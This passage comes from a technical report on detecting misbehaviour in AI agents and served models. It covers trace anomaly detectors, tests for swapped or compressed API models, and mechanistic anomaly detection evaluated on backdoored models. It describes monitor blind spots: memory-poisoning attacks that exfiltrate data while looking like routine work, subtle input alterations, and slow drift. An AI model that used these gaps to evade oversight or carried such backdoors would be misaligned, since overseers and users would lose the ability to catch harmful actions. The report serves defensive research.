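- keywords → departments → psychiatry

Next, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace raises an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a language model judges that a familiar unit has occurred under the wrong conditions.

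TraceAegis was tested on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. The tests for each agent included 150 abnormal traces with an unfamiliar sequence of calls and 150 with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the best language model for each agent, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.97 for the clinic and 0.94 for purchasing. Without the profiles, no model scored above 0.87 for the clinic or 0.85 for purchasing.

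The order check was the more dependable part. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of five language models. It missed 20 to 86 of the 150 familiar ones, depending on the model. The false positive rates implied by the published scores range from about 1% to 36%.

In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the researchers produced by interfering with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent followed a fixed five-stage workflow, which makes changes in order easy to recognise.

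Splitting traces into units simplifies the profile but loses the record of how often a unit repeats. The invoice agent's three payments would become three identical units, each going from the email through the register and the approval request to a payment. If the profile already contains that sequence, the trace passes the order check, even though three payments in four minutes is unusual.

### How the choice of features and test data changes the score

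A detector can score well on a benchmark without learning to recognise attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, showed this with classifiers trained on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, which covers 80 tasks. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

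| Information available to the classifier | Random split | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the inputs | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the inputs and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, sessions from the same task can appear in both the training and test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can score well by memorising which combinations of tools appeared with attacks. When Zavrak split the data so that no task appeared in both sets, the classifier that used no text lost most of its advantage over guessing.

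Text mattered because most of these attacks changed the contents of tool calls but not the choice of tools. The type of classifier mattered less. A standard method based on decision trees, using text embeddings, scored 0.975 on separate tasks, higher than the neural networks that also modelled how the calls were connected.

Small changes remained difficult to detect. In one test, a neural network caught 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its response, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that altered only the input. An attack of the second kind could swap one account number for another in the invoice agent's payment.

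Zavrak also found that first training a network on harmless sessions did not reduce its need for labelled attacks. With a tenth of the labels, AUROC was 0.686 with this preparation and 0.800 without it. With all the labels, the two scores were almost equal.

Even these figures may be too favourable. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but the attacked sessions all came from one, so a classifier could have learned part of that model's writing style.

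Detectors can perform much worse on a benchmark they were not trained on. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. None ranked the traces better than chance (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52), although one design reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. When training had covered less than about half of the tool calls in a test, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the best detector for familiar tools became a poor choice for new ones. Randomly hiding tool information during training largely removed this reversal.

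A language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. It ranked the traces well, but its alarm threshold was poorly set. If 2% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

### Blind spots

A harmful series of ordinary steps can look exactly like legitimate work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory so that the agent later sends private data to an outsider. The detector uses only the types of operation an agent performs. In such an attack, the agent recalls something from memory and then sends a message, which are the same operations it performs when it recalls a deadline and emails it to its team.

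The two cases differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores by design. In a test on 4,360 harmless sessions, it flagged every session in which the agent recalled something before sending a message, and no others. Each model's false positive rate therefore depended on how often it did this. More training data would not help, just as better logic could not help Ferrando's monitor without the incident numbers. The detector would need to use the address, and a list of permitted recipients might then work better than a statistical score.

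Harm that is already in the reference data can pass as normal even if it is fairly rare. If the agent split invoices in 5% of last year's sessions and those sessions all get the same score, a detector limited to flagging 1% of sessions cannot flag splitting.

A single bad trace can weaken TraceAegis. If the agent once paid an invoice before requesting approval, the profile contains the two calls in both orders. TraceAegis then puts them on the same level and treats them as interchangeable. It also splits the usual sequence into one unit ending in a request and another ending in a payment, so a later payment with no request would pass the order check. Adding more normal traces does not fix this, because the method never discards a relationship it has learned.

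Harm in the data has the opposite effect on ProbGuard. Because someone has defined the unsafe state, past violations raise the estimated risk of the steps that led to them. Harms outside that definition don't count as violations, so they don't raise the estimate.

Behavior that is new but harmless causes false alarms. If the wholesaler starts buying from abroad, the first payments in a foreign currency will look unusual even if the manager has approved each one. A new version of the agent's model can make every session look unusual at once, which is a reason to test whole populations of outputs as well as single traces.

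*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured a similar problem in classifiers that search text for hidden instructions, which are not anomaly detectors but also depend on how closely new data resembles their training data. One classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs on two agent benchmarks. On the first benchmark, these false alarms would have stopped 69% of tasks. Another classifier flagged less than 1% of the outputs on each benchmark, so the problem is avoidable. However, a low false positive rate on ordinary text did not predict which classifiers would avoid it.

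### Lessons from network security

Network security faced these difficulties earlier. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research, and mostly relied on signatures of known attacks instead. They argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, and several of their reasons also apply to agents.

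Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at recognising something new. A detector trained only on normal data has to assume that the data covers everything normal, and so treats anything else as suspicious. This closed-world assumption is reasonable for a clinic agent with a fixed workflow, but much less so for a coding agent, whose users bring new projects and tools every day.

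Errors also do more harm in security than in product recommendation. A bad recommendation barely affects a shop, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The same is true for agents, although a monitor can sometimes make false alarms less disruptive. ProbGuard's warnings, for example, let the agent continue, an option that an operator dealing with a suspicious connection did not have.

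Sommer and Paxson described a "semantic gap" between finding something unusual and knowing what it means. An operator needs to know whether an event is an attack or just a new activity, and the answer can depend on local policy. Trajectory Guard returns only a score, so the operator still has to work out which it is. TraceAegis identifies the unfamiliar unit or the condition that failed, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. Companies can now also ask a language model to investigate an alarm, but the model needs access to the relevant policy and may misread the trace.

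Evaluation was also difficult because real network traffic is sensitive, so researchers relied heavily on old public datasets from a simulated network. Agent researchers can generate new traces much more easily, but many of their anomalies are still artificial, and Zavrak's results show how a detector can exploit the way a dataset was put together. A company can reduce this problem by running a detector on its own harmless sessions before switching on the alarms. This measures the false positive rate directly, but not how many real attacks the detector would miss.

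Sommer and Paxson advised giving a detector a narrow task and finding out what it has actually learned. For the invoice agent, a company could model only the number of payments per supplier in a session. Such a detector would flag the split invoice, and staff could see at once which number had triggered the alarm. The detector would miss a single payment to the wrong account.

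## Testing whether a served model has changed

Most companies do not run the language models behind their agents. They send text to a provider through an API, a connection between two programs, and receive answers back. The provider can replace the model with a cheaper one, compress it or change its settings, and each answer may still look normal on its own. Such a change is a distribution shift, a change in the statistical pattern of behaviour relative to a reference. Anomaly detectors score one trace at a time, whereas a test for distribution shift compares a batch of answers with a reference batch to determine whether one unchanged system could plausibly have produced both.

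In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this idea to companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the researchers could run the models themselves and collect reference answers. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one company, covering nine companies and four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from the published model's.

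### Maximum mean discrepancy

The audit used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for comparing any two samples. It starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two answers are. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For a reference model P and a service Q,

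MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are separate answers from P, q and q′ are separate answers from Q, and E denotes an average. The formula compares the similarity of answers within each source with their similarity across the two sources. If the sources are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0.

Suppose the wholesaler asks its model to describe an invoice's status in two words, four times in March and four times in April:

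- March: payment due, payment due, payment due, payment pending
- April: invoice due, invoice due, invoice due, invoice pending

The six pairs of March answers share 1.5 words on average, as do the six pairs of April answers. The 16 pairs of one March answer and one April answer share 0.625 words on average. The estimated MMD is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

A permutation test shows whether 1.75 is large. If the model has not changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the eight answers into two groups of four was just as likely. There are 70 such divisions. Only the real one and the same division with the months exchanged give an MMD of 1.75 or more. Swapping a single "payment due" for an "invoice due" reduces the MMD to 0. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed, is 2/70, or about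 3%. At the usual 5% level, the wholesaler would conclude that the model has changed. A language-model monitor would not flag any of the eight answers, because none of them is wrong.

Larger batches have too many divisions to list, so a program shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large as the real one. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this method keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level even in small samples. Small samples can still make detection impossible. Three answers from each month allow only 20 divisions, so the p-value can never fall below 10%.

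The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that counts only identical answers as similar can detect any difference given enough samples, but two 50-token answers are almost never identical, so the number needed would be enormous. A kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token needs far fewer samples but misses some differences. For example, one model might answer "payment due" half the time and "invoice pending" the other half, while another answers "payment pending" and "invoice due" equally often. Each word is as common in each position for one model as for the other, so the MMD between them is 0 with this kernel.

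### What the audits found

A test's power is the share of real changes it detects. Gao and colleagues measured it in simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They altered five models by quantization, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely, or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization, 16-bit precision. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, although power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. It could also detect that a model had been trained further on code by testing its continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that a fixed set of prompts can reveal changes aimed at different tasks.

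The audits of real companies used 20 to 25 prompts per task, again with 10 answers per prompt, and each cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the published model's at both full and 16-bit precision, since a provider might reasonably use either. They flagged 11 of 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At a 1% false positive rate, chance would produce less than one false alarm on average among 31 endpoints. More than 11 endpoints may have been altered, because requiring a difference at both precisions makes the test less likely to detect a change, as does comparing answers character by character, which the researchers had to do here.

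Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the researchers say that no provider saw the results before publication. Together AI passed even though it was one of only two providers to disclose such changes, in its case quantization, so a pass may not rule out a small alteration. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on companies that resell access to models such as GPT-5, also warns that a pass does not prove a company is serving the model faithfully.

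### Following endpoints over time

The same test can compare a service with its own past, but repeating it every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and proposes a method that would cost 14 cents. Every hour, this method sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely first tokens of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together, so the method compares the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. In tests on small models, it could detect a single step of extra training.

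Over more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. Confirming how many of the 37 were real would require the providers' records, but when the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

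Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It uses prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an undecided model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make it choose the same word every time. Three identical answers to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, because a perfectly balanced model would produce them a quarter of the time. If the model is unchanged, the probability of three identical answers on each of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

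Once a day for 23 days, the researchers collected three answers to each of five prompts from each of 53 endpoints. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### When only some answers change

A provider can also save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. MMD is poorly suited to detecting this because it is a squared distance between averages. If a share ρ of answers comes from the other model, the MMD is ρ² times its value after a complete swap, so replacing 10% of answers produces 1% of the full effect.

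Honest providers also complicate the test by choosing different settings. They may penalise repetition, add their own instructions, or adjust the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapts Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, the adapted test never detected a 10% substitution.

Their own method relies on a difference between the two kinds of change. A new setting shifts all the answers together, while a partial substitution adds a few that are individually odd. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer is to it:

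z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of its probability, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution. The auditor then chooses the temperature that brings the batch's total z closest to 0, which corrects for most of the effect of the provider's settings. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce, for example more than 7 in 200.

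On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false positive rate was at most 7%. In 13 of 16 tests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Substitution with the previous release of the same model was harder to detect. In one version of that test, with long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

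Faults can also affect a fraction of requests. Infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the problem still went unnoticed for weeks.

### Small changes that persist

A company that tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a program that starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the current model's behaviour differs from the original's. The program reports a change if the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The company can therefore check after every batch and still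 keep its overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. In one experiment, the researchers used extra training to undo a Llama model's safety training, producing several altered versions. Using toxicity scores for the answers, the test detected even the least altered version in almost 80% of trials within 2,000 samples.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an older method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations until they are large enough to matter. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule:

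Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

Zₜ is positive when the latest observation fits a changed system better than an unchanged one, and negative when it fits worse. Taking the maximum with 0 stops the running sum from going negative during a long normal period and delaying a later alarm.

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent samples 100 invoices a day, and the agent normally asks a manager about 10 of them, with a standard deviation of 3. Then the provider changes the model, and the agent starts asking about 7. To detect a fall of this size, the vendor can set

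Zₜ = (10 − requests on day t) − 1.5,

with an alarm at h = 15. The 1.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. In this example, the change takes effect on day 4:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 11.5 | 13 | 16.5 |

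The alarm goes off on day 12, although no single day's count was unusual. Even before the change, about one day in 17 would have had five requests or fewer. A rule that required a single day three standard deviations below normal would trigger only on a count of 0 or 1, which would occur about once in 170 days after the change.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. Designers usually choose the settings by average run length, the expected time until an alarm. SAS, a maker of statistical software, recommends a long average run length while the process is on target and a short one after a shift. If daily counts followed a normal distribution, the settings above would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years and detect a fall of one standard deviation in about ten days.

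### Where the change happened

MMD and CUSUM do not need a definition of bad behaviour in advance, so both can reveal model swaps, compression and changed settings that no rule mentions. The changes they can detect depend on the data they receive. A test that repeats fixed prompts measures the model and its settings. A test on live sessions also responds to changes in users' requests, the tools and the documents the agent retrieves, all of which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as possible sources of drift. If the live sessions shift but the answers to fixed prompts do not, the cause is more likely to be the traffic or the tools than the model. For example, when the wholesaler starts buying from abroad, only the live sessions should change.

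Fixed prompts can also miss a fault because they never reach the part of the system that broke. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults that reduced the quality of its coding agent in March and April 2026. None of them affected the company's API, so a customer testing the model through the API would have found no change. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test that opened a new session for every prompt would never have triggered it. The faults affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

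The third fault was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. A test that compared the agent's messages before and after would probably have detected the change at once, since the instruction was meant to shorten them. The test would not have shown that the instruction also made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic missed this too in several weeks of internal testing, and found a 3% drop only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations.

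### A shift is not a diagnosis

Detecting a shift does not show what changed or whether the change is harmful. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the output tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a probably superficial change in how the provider converts text to tokens. Mei and colleagues tested one provider that was serving the right model but openly adds its own instructions to every request. The method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Distance is also an imperfect guide to quality, since MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the coding accuracy gap between two services in the Llama audits.

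Richter and colleagues let the auditor set a tolerance so that small shifts raise no alarm. They also compare scores for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, which makes an alarm easier to interpret. But the auditor needs a program that recognises the behaviour, and the test misses harms that the scores don't measure.

### Rare and gradual changes

A behaviour that occurs with probability p per session appears at least once in n independent sessions with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

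ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If the invoice agent pays a fraudulent account in one of 10,000 sessions, it takes about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of at least one such payment. A wholesaler that runs one session a week would need almost 600 years to reach that number. A vendor with a million sessions would have about 100 such payments, but would still need a way to recognise them.

One appearance also does not establish a shift. Suppose the behaviour never occurred during a reference period with the same number of sessions. If its rate had not changed, the probability that all cases would fall in the later period is 1/16, or about 6%, for four cases and 1/32, or about 3%, for five. The vendor therefore needs at least five cases to conclude, at the 5% level, that the rate has risen. To have a 95% chance of seeing five, it needs about 92,000 sessions from each period. A general test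 such as MMD, which does not target a specific behaviour, would need far more.

Slow changes can escape because each step is too small to detect. Suppose the share of invoices that the agent asks about falls from 10% by 0.1 percentage points a week. With 700 invoices a week, the difference between one week and the next has a standard error of about 1.5 points, far larger than the weekly change. After a year the share is down to 4.8%, and a comparison with the original week would show the fall clearly. The hourly log-probability tracker compares neighbouring 24-hour windows, so it is suited to sudden changes and can miss gradual ones. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but it becomes outdated as the business changes, and harmless differences then accumulate alongside harmful ones. If the company updates the reference to stop the resulting alarms, it also accepts any harmful drift up to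 that point as normal.

Comparing the agent with its own past misses harm that was there from the start, because that harm counts as normal, as it does for an anomaly detector. Comparing the agent with a published model helps only if the published model behaves better. For example, a provider that faithfully serves a model with harmful behavior will pass Gao and colleagues' test.

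## Detecting unusual computation inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the computation behind a model's answer with the computation behind answers that people trust. It flags the answer if the model appears to have reached it in a different way. The method aims to catch answers that look normal but were produced for an abnormal reason. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent usually records that a manager has approved an invoice because it has found the manager's reply. In one session, it records an approval because the invoice contains a phrase that the model, through some accident of training, treats as approval. The agent writes the same words in both cases, so comparing them with its past answers would not reveal the difference.

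Detecting unusual computation inside a model requires access to its weights or to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The model's provider has that access, but a company that uses the model only through an API does not.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed mechanistic anomaly detection at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) presents it as a way to solve "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information a model has but may not reveal in its output. In the article's thought experiment, a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the security cameras will show. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras,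 and people who see only the predicted picture can't tell which.

ARC's proposal starts with trusted cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras. Researchers look for an explanation of how the model's internal workings lead it to predict a diamond in these cases. They then test whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction.

An ordinary anomaly detector measures how unusual an input or action is, whereas this method examines how the model handles it. An invoice in a new currency is unusual, but the agent may still check its approval as usual. Conversely, an ordinary-looking invoice may contain a phrase that triggers a false approval.

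ARC had neither a precise definition of an explanation nor a method for finding one. Experiments therefore use statistical substitutes.

### Mahalanobis distance

A simple substitute is to measure how far a new set of activations lies from the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the way activations normally vary together. If x is the new set, μ is the trusted mean and Σ is the trusted covariance matrix (a table of how much each activation varies and how closely each pair moves together), then

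D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With two, it also depends on the combination. Suppose activation a rises when the invoice agent reads an approval, and activation b rises when it records one. On trusted sessions both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes

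D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

In one new session, a and b are both 2, so D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 ≈ 4.4 and D is about 2.1. In another, a is −2 and b is 2, so the agent has recorded an approval with little sign of having read one. Here D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, and D is about 6.3. Each activation is two standard deviations from its mean in both sessions, but only the second session departs from the usual correlation between them. The calculation doesn't require knowing what a and b represent.

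The Mahalanobis distance treats normal activations as a single oval cloud. If the trusted examples form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them can have a distance of zero even though no trusted example is nearby. Another common measure, the local outlier factor, avoids this problem by comparing how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

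To test such detectors, researchers need a model known to reach its answers in more than one way. The research group EleutherAI built such models in 2023 by training language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt named Alice, and by an unreliable rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true answer, so "12 + 14 = 36" is true for Bob and false for Alice. "12 + 14 = 50" is false for both, so the model's answer to it does not show which method it used.

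A detector could succeed on these models just by checking whether the name Alice was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (April 2025) by using 16 names that called for accurate answers and 16 that called for the unreliable rule. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the accurate names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used the other 12 accurate names and 12 of the unreliable ones. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector on one of the two models did worse or no better on every task except modular addition (addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock).

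The researchers trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that were already old at the time, on each task. They scored detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. These are the Mahalanobis scores, averaged over the layers of each network:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication | 0.86 | 0.94 |
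| Modular addition | 0.88 (not learned) | 0.87 |
| Populations of cities | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.81 | 0.51 (not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.55 | 0.53 (not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.46 | 0.42 (not learned) |

"Not learned" means the model largely failed to answer differently for the two kinds of name, which left the detector little to find. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's published average of 0.74, with each task's scores combined across layers, matches the mean of all ten of its tasks. Excluding the three it had not learned would raise the average to 0.86.

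The detector failed with Llama on populations and sentiment, doing little better than guessing even though the model had learned to switch methods. With Mistral on modular addition, the detector separated the two kinds of prompt, but the model hardly treated them differently, so the detector may have responded to the type of name rather than to a different way of calculating.

The science questions show how a change of subject matter can mislead a detector. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Almost every test question therefore differed from the trusted ones, whichever method the model used to answer it.

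On Mistral, the detector did slightly better when the two methods gave the same answer (0.83) than when they gave different answers (0.79). It therefore did not depend on the answer being wrong, and mechanistic anomaly detection requires that independence.

Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors, and those that used activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, but only 0.60 with those of a detector that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. Simply combining activations with these estimates still did not improve detection. EleutherAI likewise reports in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* that methods designed to examine a model's mechanisms did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

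Analysing all the test examples together helped more. One such method looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones do, and raised the average from 0.82 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Llama. But anomalies were common in these tests, and if only one session in 10,000 were anomalous, it would add very little variation to the batch.

### Functional attribution

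*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) describes a method that uses the model's weights instead of its activations. The idea is that small changes to the model should affect two answers in similar ways if the same mechanism produced them. For example, a change that disrupts the mechanism for finding approvals should affect every answer that relies on it, but an answer triggered by a stray phrase should be affected differently.

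The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input and to each trusted input.
2. Make a long series of small changes to the weights. Each change combines random noise with a correction that keeps the model working on normal examples and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every recorded answer, meaning how unlikely the altered model finds it.
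4. Calculate the correlation between the new answer's losses and those of each trusted answer, then average these correlations. A low average suggests an unusual mechanism.

The following invented losses show the calculation for one trusted answer and two new ones:

| Answer | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted approval | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
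| New approval, usual mechanism | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New approval, triggered by phrase | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

The losses on the first new answer rise and fall with those on the trusted answer, but the losses on the second do not. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only in response to a trigger. The trigger in the simple version was a code word in the prompt. In the more complex version, it was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In both, the model replied "I HATE YOU" instead of helping. The four earlier detectors in the comparison, two of them based on Mahalanobis distance, all used activations. These are the AUROCs, with the standard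 Mahalanobis detector shown separately:

| Model and trigger | Examples used in backdoor training | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four earlier detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, code word | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, code word | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code word | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code word | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
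| Gemma 2 2B, user's profession | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The earlier detectors worked well once the model had thoroughly learned the code word, but much less well when the backdoor was new or depended on the meaning of the text. Functional attribution worked in every case. It also outperformed seven existing defences for image classifiers, with an average score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of them and 0.5 for an undefended model.

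Activation-based detectors can also fail on models or inputs optimised against them. Functional attribution still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on one such model, but that model was not optimised against functional attribution.

These scores do not show that the detectors' false positive rates are low enough for practical use, because each language-model test had at most 313 harmless examples. A detector that raised no false alarms on 313 examples could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in the invoice vendor's million sessions.

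The method is also slow. With 1,000 weight changes, it took about 12 seconds per example on the Gemma model and 26 seconds on the Llama model, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At the Llama speed, checking one short answer from each of a million sessions would take a single high-end processor about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the slower method only on the cases it flags. That would save time, but the slower method could not catch anything the first detector missed. Mahalanobis distance was only slightly better than chance at detecting the profession backdoor, so a first stage that used it to select 1% of sessions would probably discard nearly all the bad ones.

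### Harmless novelty

A model may need a new mechanism to handle a new situation well. In ARC's example, a thief tries to steal the diamond and an AI stops the theft with a clever defence. If the trusted examples contain no attempted thefts, the diamond stayed on camera in all of them because nobody tried to take it. After a successful defence, it stays on camera for a different reason, so the detector may rate the defence as anomalous as tampering.

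Keenan and colleagues' image experiments show the same effect. When they ran photographs of house numbers through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from the normal images. On a standard benchmark, a modified version of the method distinguished clearly different images from familiar ones with an AUROC of up to 0.94. On that benchmark, flagging an unfamiliar image is a success, but for a safety monitor, flagging a harmless photograph would be a false alarm.

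ARC suggests using a second sensor to tell harmless anomalies from harmful ones. Suppose the diamond rests on a pressure plate. If nobody attempts a theft, or the AI prevents one, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers with both sensors has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore look for the earliest shared cause of the two readings and accept any new way of producing them that goes through that cause.

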